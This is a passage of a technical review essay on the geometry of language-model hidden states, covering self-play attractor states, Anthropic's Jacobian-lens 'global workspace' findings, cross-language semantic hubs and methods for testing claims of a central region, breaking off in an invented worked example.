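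Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes what the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. When copies of Claude talked with each other in open-ended conversations, they tended towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarize the card as reporting this in more than 90 percent of self-play conversations, and describe the copies moving from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary.

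This may happen because each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. A small tendency that grew by 10 percent with every message would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages. Amplification would explain why a conversation moves away from its starting point, but not why it settles where it does.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the same spiritual bliss state in seven models. Each model talked to itself in five dialogues of 60 messages, which opened with "Hello!" and had no set task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned stretches of each dialogue to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5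 mostly remained in earlier phases.

Spiritual bliss thus occurs in Claude and some other models, but not in all. Models repeatedly reached this state and stayed in it for a long time, as they would if it were an attractor, but all the dialogues began in the same way, so they provide little evidence about the size of its basin. The six-phase scale also measures progress along a single path towards bliss, so if Grok settled into a different kind of stable state, the scale would record it only as an early phase.

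Nobody has interrupted the dialogues and then let them continue. Lopez-Sola and colleagues came close by adding survey questions or harmful requests to finished dialogues to see how the models would answer. Letting the two copies of the model resume their conversation after such an interruption would show whether they return to bliss.

### Where debates end

Ko and Geiping studied more ordinary conversations. Their main comparison covers seven models and 20 controversial topics. Two copies of a model, or two different models, debated each topic for 20 turns, one in support and one opposed. They used SBERT, a separate model that represents the meaning of a text, to turn every response into a vector of 384 coordinates. They then subtracted the average vector for each topic and compared the final responses.

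In self-play, the models started in a shared region and moved apart, each towards its own region. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The regions correspond to recognizable habits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and Grok remained the most adversarial.

The score that the researchers use to show that these regions are separate is less convincing. For model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B, by the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centroid. They take a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But if W_A and W_B are the two models' average squared distances from their centroids μ_A and μ_B, the score equals

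1 + (W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / W_A.

The score is above 1 for practically any two sets of points, and two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2, and the highest is 4.08, for Gemini Flash. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are therefore better evidence for model-specific regions than the score.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* also states in its abstract that the endpoints depend more on the model than on the topic. The distances cannot establish this, because subtracting each topic's average removes most of the difference between topics before the comparison.

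Debates between different models show how easily a partner can shift these endpoints. On a line from a model's own self-play endpoint (0) to its partner's (1), GPT-4.1 nano ended at 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku at 0.27. Models also moved considerably off this line, so they did not simply settle between the two endpoints. The partner's influence continues throughout the debate, so testing whether a model returns to its own endpoint would require removing that influence, for example by replacing the partner halfway through with a copy of the first model.

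### Text embeddings and hidden states

The self-play studies measure positions in SBERT's latent space, not in those of the conversing models. SBERT's only input is the finished text, so if Grok and Claude wrote the same sentence, it would have the same SBERT vector, although the hidden states behind it would differ and might not even have the same number of coordinates. A region of text-embedding space corresponds to a kind of writing. Such regions are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether a model's hidden states gather anywhere.

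The Assistant Axis, in contrast, is a direction in a model's hidden states. The two kinds of measurement might be related, since extreme steering away from the assistant also produced mystical prose. If spiritual bliss lies in that direction, some models move away from the assistant during self-play. Researchers could check by recording the hidden states of an open model during self-play and projecting them onto its Assistant Axis.

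### Paraphrases of an identity

A tight cluster of hidden states is not necessarily an attractor. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) tested a 609-word document that defines the identity, priorities and memory structure of an AI agent called YAR. Vasilenko ran Llama 3.1 8B on the original, seven paraphrases and seven documents of similar form about other agents, such as a fitness coach and a legal advisor, then averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each document.

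At layer 24, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.007 among the versions of YAR's document and 0.022 between those versions and the other agents' documents. These distances correspond to angles of about 7 and 12 degrees. The pattern was the same in Gemma 2 9B.

But the paraphrases share their subject and much of their vocabulary, so their averages should be similar whether or not anything pulls them together. A control experiment confirms that the effect is general, since seven paraphrases of a document about a financial analyst also formed a tight cluster, with an average distance of 0.008. YAR's cluster was somewhat tighter, but its document was also about four times as long.

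The cluster disappeared when Vasilenko used only the hidden state at the last token. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 among versions of YAR's document and 0.238 between different agents. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so we might expect an identity that had placed the model in a special region to show up there.

Closeness to the cluster can also have little to do with identity. At layer 24, a short neutral prompt was 0.762 from the cluster's centroid, and the original document was 0.006 from it. A scientific paper describing YAR closed 65 percent of that gap, but an unrelated paper on protein folding closed 55 percent, so most of the apparent movement toward the cluster came from processing a long text of any kind.

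Showing that a tight cluster is an attractor requires disturbing the model's state and checking whether it returns. In this experiment the model read each document once, without any such disturbance. Despite the paper's title, Vasilenko claims only "attractor-like geometry" and leaves the dynamics open.

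## Shared workspaces and cross-language hubs

Some representations could be central to a language model because many computations write to them and read from them, just as a railway junction is central because many lines use it, wherever it lies on the map. Supporting this claim requires evidence that many computations use these representations, but it doesn't require finding a mean or a cluster.

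The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialized processes in parallel and that a few of their results enter a shared store the others can read. The researchers looked for representations that play a similar role in Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

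### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses three steps to find which directions in a hidden state make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later.

The first step measures how sensitive the final hidden states are to a change in an earlier one. Adding a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones by approximately Kδ, where K is a matrix called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier state.

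The second step averages these matrices over starting positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average keeps effects that recur and cancels those that depend on context. Suppose a nudge in direction a raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one text and by 1 in another. A nudge in direction b raises it by 3 in the first text and lowers it by 3 in the second. The averages are 1.5 for a and 0 for b, although b had the larger effect in each text.

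The third step multiplies the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ. The product has one row per token, and the row for token y is

v_y = J_ℓᵀ w_y,

where w_y is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Apart from the final normalization, the dot product v_y·h estimates how strongly a hidden state h disposes the model to produce y. Sorting the tokens by this score gives a list of words for any hidden state. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

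For the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens ranks "spider" highly in Claude's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the hidden states' components along "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reports the result of a similar prompt on the open model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 of 34, but "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

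### A union of cones

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so combinations of the J-lens vectors can usually produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients, where k is typically no more than 25.

Each set of 25 vectors generates a cone with its tip at the origin, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. A model with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have more than 10¹⁰² of them. If each set contained only one vector (k = 1), the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin.

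This shape extends indefinitely, because a cone contains every positive multiple of its members, so it is not a ball around a point. It is also not a linear subspace, which would contain the sum of any two members and the negative of each one. The sum of two members of the J-space can require 50 vectors, and the negative of a member would have negative coefficients. The average of many members will usually lie outside the J-space too, because it requires too many vectors. The cones all share only the origin, which has no direction for the next block to use.

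The J-space also depends on a shared offset in the unembedding rows that training need not fix. In an untied model, adding the same vector c to every row changes no prediction, but it adds J_ℓᵀc to every J-lens vector. The ranking of words stays the same, but the cones move, and so does the part of a hidden state that counts as lying in the J-space.

### Evidence that the J-space is privileged

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that persist over many tokens, and in the last few layers they shift to the next token.

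In one test of the lower boundary that did not use the lens, the researchers replaced a country's token embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country's usual state to the other's as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one of the two states and switched abruptly at a threshold.

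Within this band, a hidden state typically contains about 25 J-lens vectors at above-chance strength. Together they explain at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what a random set of the same number of vectors explains. This figure is a share of variance, so it does not imply that the J-space is confined to a tenth of the dimensions.

To test whether this small share matters more than the rest, the researchers split other vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to infer an unstated fact to reach an answer.

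| Experiment | Variance in J-space part | Success with J-space part | Success with remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step inference | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the naming experiment, success meant that the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. In the inference experiment, the new answer had to become the most likely output. When the researchers held the relevant J-space components at their original values, the remainder's success rate at inference fell from 28 to 6 percent, so most of its effect had evidently passed through the J-space in later layers.

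The effect on naming is partly built in, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect future words. The effect on inference is more surprising, because the lens was built without information about which facts a question requires, yet its vectors changed the model's conclusions.

#### What suppression impairs

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were essentially unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps,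 perhaps because the text then held results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

A more selective test gave the model passages without naming their language. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped the J-lens components for "Spanish" and "French", it named Victor Hugo. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore represent the language in at least two forms, and the one that keeps the text in Spanish does not depend on the J-space.

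#### Connections with the weights

A shared workspace should have unusually many connections to the rest of the model. Gurnee and colleagues fed single vectors into the next feed-forward block and measured the ratio of the output's length to the output length for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the ratio was close to 1 before layer 38 and reached about 10 in the workspace layers. For vectors that individual neurons write to the residual stream, it stayed near 1 throughout.

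They also matched each neuron's weights with the most similar vector in a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half weights of neurons in neighbouring layers. In the workspace layers, the best match was a J-lens vector for 60 to 65 percent of neurons, modestly above the 50 percent expected by chance. In earlier layers, the figure was about 15 percent.

The researchers selected the 1 percent of attention heads that best amplified J-lens vectors and copied them faithfully between positions. As a control, they rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and selected the best heads for the rotated vectors. These heads were clearly worse at copying and amplifying. When the researchers disabled the original heads, the model could name a concept injected into its hidden states in only 9 percent of trials, down from 54 percent. Disabling the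 same number of random heads in the same layers caused no reduction.

Some of this connectivity follows from the definition of the lens. The matrix J_ℓ includes the effect of the next block, so J-lens vectors will tend to be directions that this block amplifies. A random rotation removes that advantage while keeping the vectors' geometry. This objection applies less to the abrupt switch between countries at layer 38, but the switch shows that the layer is special, not that the J-space is.

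### What the averaging selects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they prove that

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on later states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well these effects agree across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A direction with a = 4, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.8 has a strength of 2.9, while one with a = 10, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.1 has a strength of only 0.9.

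The product does not include the variance of the hidden states. If a hidden state has two coordinates and the later layers use only the second, the lens will select the second even if the first varies a thousand times as much. A small share of variance is therefore not evidence for or against a workspace.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, each governed by three hidden variables. They changed how long the variables persisted, how they rotated from step to step, and how much their effect depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. The researchers take no position on whether such directions amount to a global workspace. Averaging would favour steady directions with broad effects in any network, so the evidence for a workspace has to come from the interventions.

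In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the lens differently. If hidden states were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average future state. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues do estimate the resulting error and find that, in Qwen3-8B, it is largest in the early layers, so the apparent absence of a workspace there could be a failure of the lens. Yan and colleagues also find that a few pairs of positions account for most of the influence the lens averages. Using only the most influential 10 to 20 percent of positions makes the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

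### Replications and limits

Anthropic invited separate commentaries on the work from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, from four researchers who study consciousness in AI systems, and from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but was less sure of its detailed properties and of the comparison with the brain.

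Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept. In the replication, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined. In those cases, "France" and "Paris" might both express a general Frenchness, and the model might not compute the capital from the country in a separate step.

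*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Anthropic's comparison, in which the J-lens predicted the next token worse than either of two other lenses. The J-lens is meant to find concepts that the model uses without saying them, and the GPT-2 experiments did not look for those. They did test tokens up to five places ahead, where one might expect the J-lens to have an advantage, but it did worse there too. The main fits used 30 and 150 texts rather than 1,000, though Anthropic found that 10 were enough for Claude.

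In GPT-2, excluding the first 32 positions of each text from the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Massive activations occur at the first position, so a few extreme hidden states may badly distort the average in some models.

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their work. The lens has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token, and it gives an unordered list of concepts without the relations between them. Some readouts make no sense, and nobody can yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Exchanges of concepts also fail often. A single exchange, applied to different questions about the same thing, gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of 48 with number words.

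### English in the middle layers

A workspace that serves many computations might also serve many languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* on Llama 2 models, which were trained mostly on English text. They used prompts whose correct answer was a single non-English word, such as a request to translate a French word into Chinese, and applied the logit lens at every layer. The early layers gave no meaningful answer. In the middle layers, the English word for the correct answer became more probable than the word in the target language, and only the last layers favoured the target language. They concluded that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models literally translate through English.

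Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) generalized the idea in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which proposes that inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states in the middle layers, whether they are sentences in different languages, code, arithmetic, images or sounds. The logit lens tends to decode these states into words in the model's main training language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a central hub connects brain regions specialized for sight, sound and other senses, and is unrelated to hubs in the nearest-neighbour sense.

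Similar states could be a by-product of training that the model may not use, so Wu and colleagues also intervened on them. Steering vectors made from English words changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in the expected direction. Gurnee and colleagues found a comparable effect with the J-lens. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

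These interventions are good evidence that languages share representations, but weaker evidence that the shared representations are English. A lens can describe a hidden state only as tokens, so it must assign a language even to a language-neutral state. Suppose a state contains only the concept "big", and the English and Chinese rows of the unembedding matrix both point partly towards it. If the English row is slightly longer and gives a score of 12 against 10, softmax makes the English word about seven times as probable. Nanda raises this possibility, and adds that words for the same thing in two languages probably have similar vectors. Exchanging the English words might then change the Chinese ones directly.

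In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues copied hidden states from one translation prompt into another instead of reading words out of them. They could change the concept and the output language independently. They also averaged a concept's hidden states over several languages and inserted the average. The models still translated the concept correctly, and did so better than with a state from a single language. This is strong evidence that part of the hidden state does not depend on language. It also shows that an average of hidden states can be useful, though each concept has its own average.

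How English the middle layers appear depends on the mix of languages in the training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two models trained on much more Japanese. When those two models processed Japanese, the logit lens showed both Japanese and English in their middle layers. English is therefore not a necessary intermediate language. A model may have a conceptual part shared across languages, whose nearest words depend on which languages it was trained on most.

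The semantic hub hypothesis predicts that "the cat sleeps" and its Spanish translation have more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences do. Each meaning then has its own location, and these locations must stay apart for the model to distinguish meanings, so the hub is also not a single point shared by all sentences. A test of the prediction has to compare the cosine between translations with the cosine between unrelated sentences, because the shared offset alone can make both high.

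### Stratification around the prediction direction

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (August 2026) proposed another privileged reference, the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict. Guda calls it the prediction direction and studied it in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from six families.

The method splits each hidden state into four parts: P, D, S, and F. P is the component along the prediction direction. After removing P, Guda applies principal component analysis to what remains across many prompts. D contains the leading components, S contains the next few, and F contains the rest. The size of D is set by the count of evenly used directions, which also appears in IsoScore, and is kept between 2 and 12.

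On prompts with simple one-word answers, P, D and S together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model, while F grew with model width. Disrupting D changed the output immediately and often changed the kind of task the model appeared to be doing, while disrupting S changed the output some tokens later. F was only weakly aligned with the next token, but the models could not generate text properly without it.

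The study's term "proximity" can mislead, because the layers of its stratification are ordered by variance rather than by angle. Once P is removed, the rest of a hidden state is exactly perpendicular to its prediction direction, and D comes before F because prompts differ more along D. The constant size of the narrow part is also less striking than it appears, since hidden states for 20 distinct answers would vary in at most 19 dimensions in a model of any width if each answer formed a tight cluster. Guda acknowledges that the demands of the prompts help determine the number of dimensions.

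#### What random directions would give

Guda reports that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and infers that models keep most variation away from the output. But in high dimensions, directions are usually close to perpendicular by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, most pairs of random directions are within one degree of a right angle.

The same applies to several axes at once. On average, 12/4,096 of a random direction's squared length, or 0.3 percent, lies in the space of the 12 leading components. Chance alone would therefore put the prediction direction at an angle of about 87 degrees to those components. Only a consistently larger angle would suggest that training had turned the variation away from the output.

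Such a difference would be measurable. The squared cosine between a random direction and one axis averages 1/4,096, and the average over 1,000 independent predictions would have a standard error of about 4.5 percent of that value, so a halved overlap would be easy to detect. The unembedding rows of tokens the model is not predicting would be a better baseline than random directions, because any offset or unevenness in the unembedding matrix affects them too.

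Guda's finding that prompts from the same group were less alike in F than prompts from different groups may also have a simple cause, although Guda considers it surprising and not forced by the method. If D and S capture the differences between group averages, the remainders in each group, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero. In a group of n prompts with remainders of equal length, the average cosine between different members must then be −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten prompts, while the average between groups is zero. Shuffling the groups many times and repeating the whole procedure for each shuffle would show how much of Guda's result this explains.

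The effects of disrupting D, S and F are harder to attribute to chance. The order of these effects is informative only if the disruptions are equally large. D has the most variance, so rotating it by a given angle moves the hidden state furthest. Even with equally large disruptions, the prediction direction would differ for every predicted token, so it could not mark one central region.

### A core without a centre

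Part of a latent space can be functionally important without having a special geometric position. Suppose a network's hidden states form a standard Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, and the later layers, which have no normalization, use only 25 of the coordinates. Setting this functional core to zero removes all the information the later layers can use, while setting any 25 other coordinates to zero doesn't affect what they compute. Yet the core contains only 0.6 percent of the variance, and the cloud looks the same in every direction.

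Moving the whole cloud along one of the unused coordinates would change its mean and its densest point without changing any output. A hidden state's distance from the centre would also give almost no information about its 25 important values.

The J-space's vectors span most of the residual stream, and different ones are active at different moments. According to *J-Space*, Dehaene and Naccache say that the J-space is a set of directions in shared units, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to have neurons of its own. Like the default persona measured by the Assistant Axis, the J-space concerns what a model does with its hidden states. Both the J-space and the language-neutral part of a hidden state can be present in states that lie far apart, including those for unrelated words.

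## How to test a claim about a central region

A testable claim about a central region specifies the model, the layer, the set of texts, the kind of centre and the sense in which that centre is privileged. "Llama 3 8B has a core" specifies only the model, so it is hard to test. A testable version would be that, after layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the mean hidden state over English Wikipedia is causally privileged. It also helps to write down in advance which result would count against the claim. Otherwise, a researcher could push hidden states towards a centre and treat either an unusually large or an unusually small change in the output as proof of a core.

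The claim must also stay true under every change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs unchanged, which can be checked without data. In an RMSNorm model, this requirement allows claims about angles and relative distances between hidden states but rules out claims about single coordinates.

### Null models

A measurement of the real cloud means little until it is compared with the same measurement on a null model, a cloud that lacks the supposed structure. The choice of null model can change the result a great deal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's. They counted a cosine below −0.1 as a correction, which is more than 6 standard deviations from zero for independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. When they drew the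 vectors from each layer's real updates instead, the effect survived, but a typical correction was only about 3 standard deviations out, roughly half as extreme as under the simpler null.

The most useful null for a claim about a centre is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, which reproduces only their offset and stretch. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) applies this null to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measures how much a layer lengthens each vector. Real hidden states usually grew a little, while Gaussian ones often shrank. In the layer that best separated the two in each model, a real state grew more than a Gaussian one in 96.5 to 99.7 percent of pairs, although in the last layers of Llama and Qwen the rate was close to chance. Real hidden states therefore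 have structure that their mean and covariance do not capture, at least in the middle of these models.

Finlayson and colleagues also shuffled each coordinate's values among the real states, as the khipu study did with its features. Unlike the Gaussian, shuffling gives a different cloud if one first rotates the residual stream, so a result that relies on shuffling alone fails the coordinate check.

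Testing an untrained network shows what the architecture produces by itself. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes on a trained model's residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy, but probes on a randomly initialized one reached 84 percent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features received similar interpretability scores in trained and randomized Pythia models. Recognizable themes near a proposed centre are therefore weak evidence unless an untrained network lacks them.

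Claims about empty space should also be tested against a null model. *There are walls in language models* describes voids between groups of hidden states from 64 prompts at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. But 64 points drawn from a single Gaussian in thousands of dimensions would also have empty space between them.

### Ranking points from the centre outwards

Distance from the mean is only one measure of centrality. Statistical depth gives every member of a data set a score and orders the set from the centre outwards. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a vector x in a collection F as

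D(x) = 2 − average of δ(x, y) over all y in F,

where δ is usually cosine distance. They call the deepest text the median. Unlike the mean, it is always a real member of the collection.

With cosine distance, D(x) equals 1 plus the average cosine between x and the collection. That average is the dot product of x's unit vector with the average unit vector, so depth ranks points by their angle to a single direction. It can rank points differently from Euclidean distance to the mean, but it can't independently check a centre that was itself defined by direction. High scores also do not indicate a strong centre. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, the median depth was 1.04 for a varied collection of sentence pairs and 1.85 for a set of stories and questions about where objects are, because the stories are more alike.

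Depth is more useful for comparing groups. Seegmiller and Preum estimate Q, the chance that a random member of one group, F, is less deep than a random member of another group, G, with both depths measured in F. If the groups are equally central, Q is 0.5. When F was a set of human-written sentence pairs and G was a set generated by a language model, Q was 0.41, so the generated pairs were less central. Across samples of 500 texts, Q had a standard deviation of only 0.009. The same test could show whether hidden states from a chatbot's ordinary replies are more central than those from role-play.

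Every collection of points has a deepest member, even if the points form two separate clusters, so finding one is not evidence of a centre. Another measure of depth, Tukey depth, is the smallest share of points on one side of any plane through a given point. Its advantage is that stretching the space doesn't change it. But with 4,097 points or fewer in 4,096 dimensions, a plane can normally separate any point from all the others, so they all have the same depth.

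### Plateaus and stable regions

Testing whether a model treats the centre differently requires moving hidden states and observing how the output changes, because rankings do not show this. Several experiments since 2024 show how such moves usually affect the output.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early hidden states of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial states sampled from a Gaussian had no such plateau.

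Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually changed one real state into another along a straight line, after the first layer. In one pair of prompts, both began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". As the state for "very" turned into the state for "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. They conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions with sharp boundaries. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models had hardly any. Gemma was an exception.

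The plateaus come mainly from feed-forward blocks. When Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) held the outputs of these blocks fixed in GPT-2 Large, the plateaus disappeared, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. They also found plateaus in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Each additional layer made the boundaries sharper.

A straight path between two unrelated states, such as the one from "radio" to "laundry" in GPT-J's token embeddings, passes closer to the mean than either end is. It is closest to the mean about halfway along, roughly where the output changes fastest. If the region near the mean were a stable core, one would expect the output to change slowly there.

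Finlayson and colleagues used a different method and found the same kind of barrier between real states. They measured where the combined effect of several layers spreads nearby points apart and where it draws them together. Each real state lay in a basin, where points are drawn together, and a region where points are spread apart separated it from the next basin. Pairs of Gaussian states mostly shared a basin. The researchers call the basins of real states privileged, but there are many of them. The basin that Gaussian states share may be a better candidate for a central region, and an obvious next test would be whether it surrounds the mean. It would be an odd core, though, because real states lie in basins of their own.

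These basins affect what a model writes. To turn English output into Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues added the difference between the two languages' centroids to hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. They adjusted the strength of this addition for each state so that the state landed in the neighbouring basin. On new kinds of text, 77.9 percent of tokens were Chinese, compared with 74.8 percent using the best fixed strength. The gain was modest but statistically significant.

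Some directions also lead out of a plateau with a smaller push than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned hidden states towards concepts such as gender and wealth, and towards mixtures of two concepts. They summarized the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the two concepts alone do. For concept directions, p was about 2.3 in models from six families, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5 percent larger than either direction alone. Differences between randomly paired real states gave a p of about 2, so the preference does not come from the shape of the cloud alone. This is evidence for many slightly privileged directions rather than for a privileged region.

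### Moving hidden states towards the centre

The simplest way to move a hidden state x towards a centre c is part of the way along a straight line, as Shafran and colleagues did with their centroids. The direction of this move is c − x, so it also subtracts part of the original state.

A push towards the mean could change the output merely by erasing part of the hidden state. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed how this kind of erasure can mislead. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that moving a state towards another real state changed the output sooner than moving it towards a Gaussian one. Both moves subtract part of the original state. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated states as the direction, the real and Gaussian versions had almost the same effect, which was smaller than before. Heimersheim has since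 added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in that result.

Turning the state by a fixed angle removes some of this problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · d,

where d is a unit vector at right angles to x. To turn x towards a centre, one takes the centre's direction, removes its component along x and rescales the rest to length 1. Every move through the same angle then keeps the same share of x and the same length.

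A test that adds a vector to the hidden states needs a sensible unit for the vector's size. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) uses the median length of the hidden states on a reference passage, leaving out the first token, so a dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30 percent as long as a typical state.

The controls should include random directions, differences between two Gaussian states and differences between two other real states. Random directions alone are too weak a control, because they mostly point where hidden states never vary. Replacing a whole state with another real state also tests something different from replacing it with a random vector. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the hidden state at a name with one from a prompt that differs only in that name, or with a random vector of the same length. Both replacements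 disrupt the original state, but only the real one introduces another identity.

The usual measure of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. If a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, and now gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.08. The divergence measures the size of a change but not its content, so researchers should also compare the texts the model then writes, preferably without knowing which move produced which text.

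### Repeating the test

Researchers should compute the centre from one set of texts and test it on another, then repeat the test at other layers. If they pick a best layer, they should do so before looking at the final test data, because the highest of 15 scores will look good by chance.

A test needs to keep attention sinks in the input but leave them out of the sample. Deleting the first token just makes another token the sink. Finlayson and colleagues kept a start token in their experiments because removing all context could give the one remaining token's vector a huge length.

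Another test is to retrain the same model from a different random seed and check whether the central region reappears. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that the residual stream varies much less between such runs than individual attention heads do, so a real central region has a fair chance of reappearing. The comparison has to use angles, rankings or effects on the output, because the coordinates of one run do not correspond to those of another. Gemma was an exception in the work on stable regions, so a claim about transformers in general also needs to be tested on several model families.

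### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model has 32 layers, uses RMSNorm and has hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The claim is that the mean hidden state after layer 16, over a mixture of prose, code and dialogue, is causally privileged. If so, turning a hidden state 30 degrees towards the mean should change the next-token probabilities more than comparable turns in other directions do. The claim passes the coordinate check because it concerns angles and outputs.

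The researchers collect 20,000 hidden states, excluding first tokens and other extreme vectors. They compute the mean from half of the states and use the other half for testing. The states have a typical length of 10 and the mean has a length of 6, so a typical state is at a distance of 8 from the mean and an angle of 53 degrees from the mean's direction.

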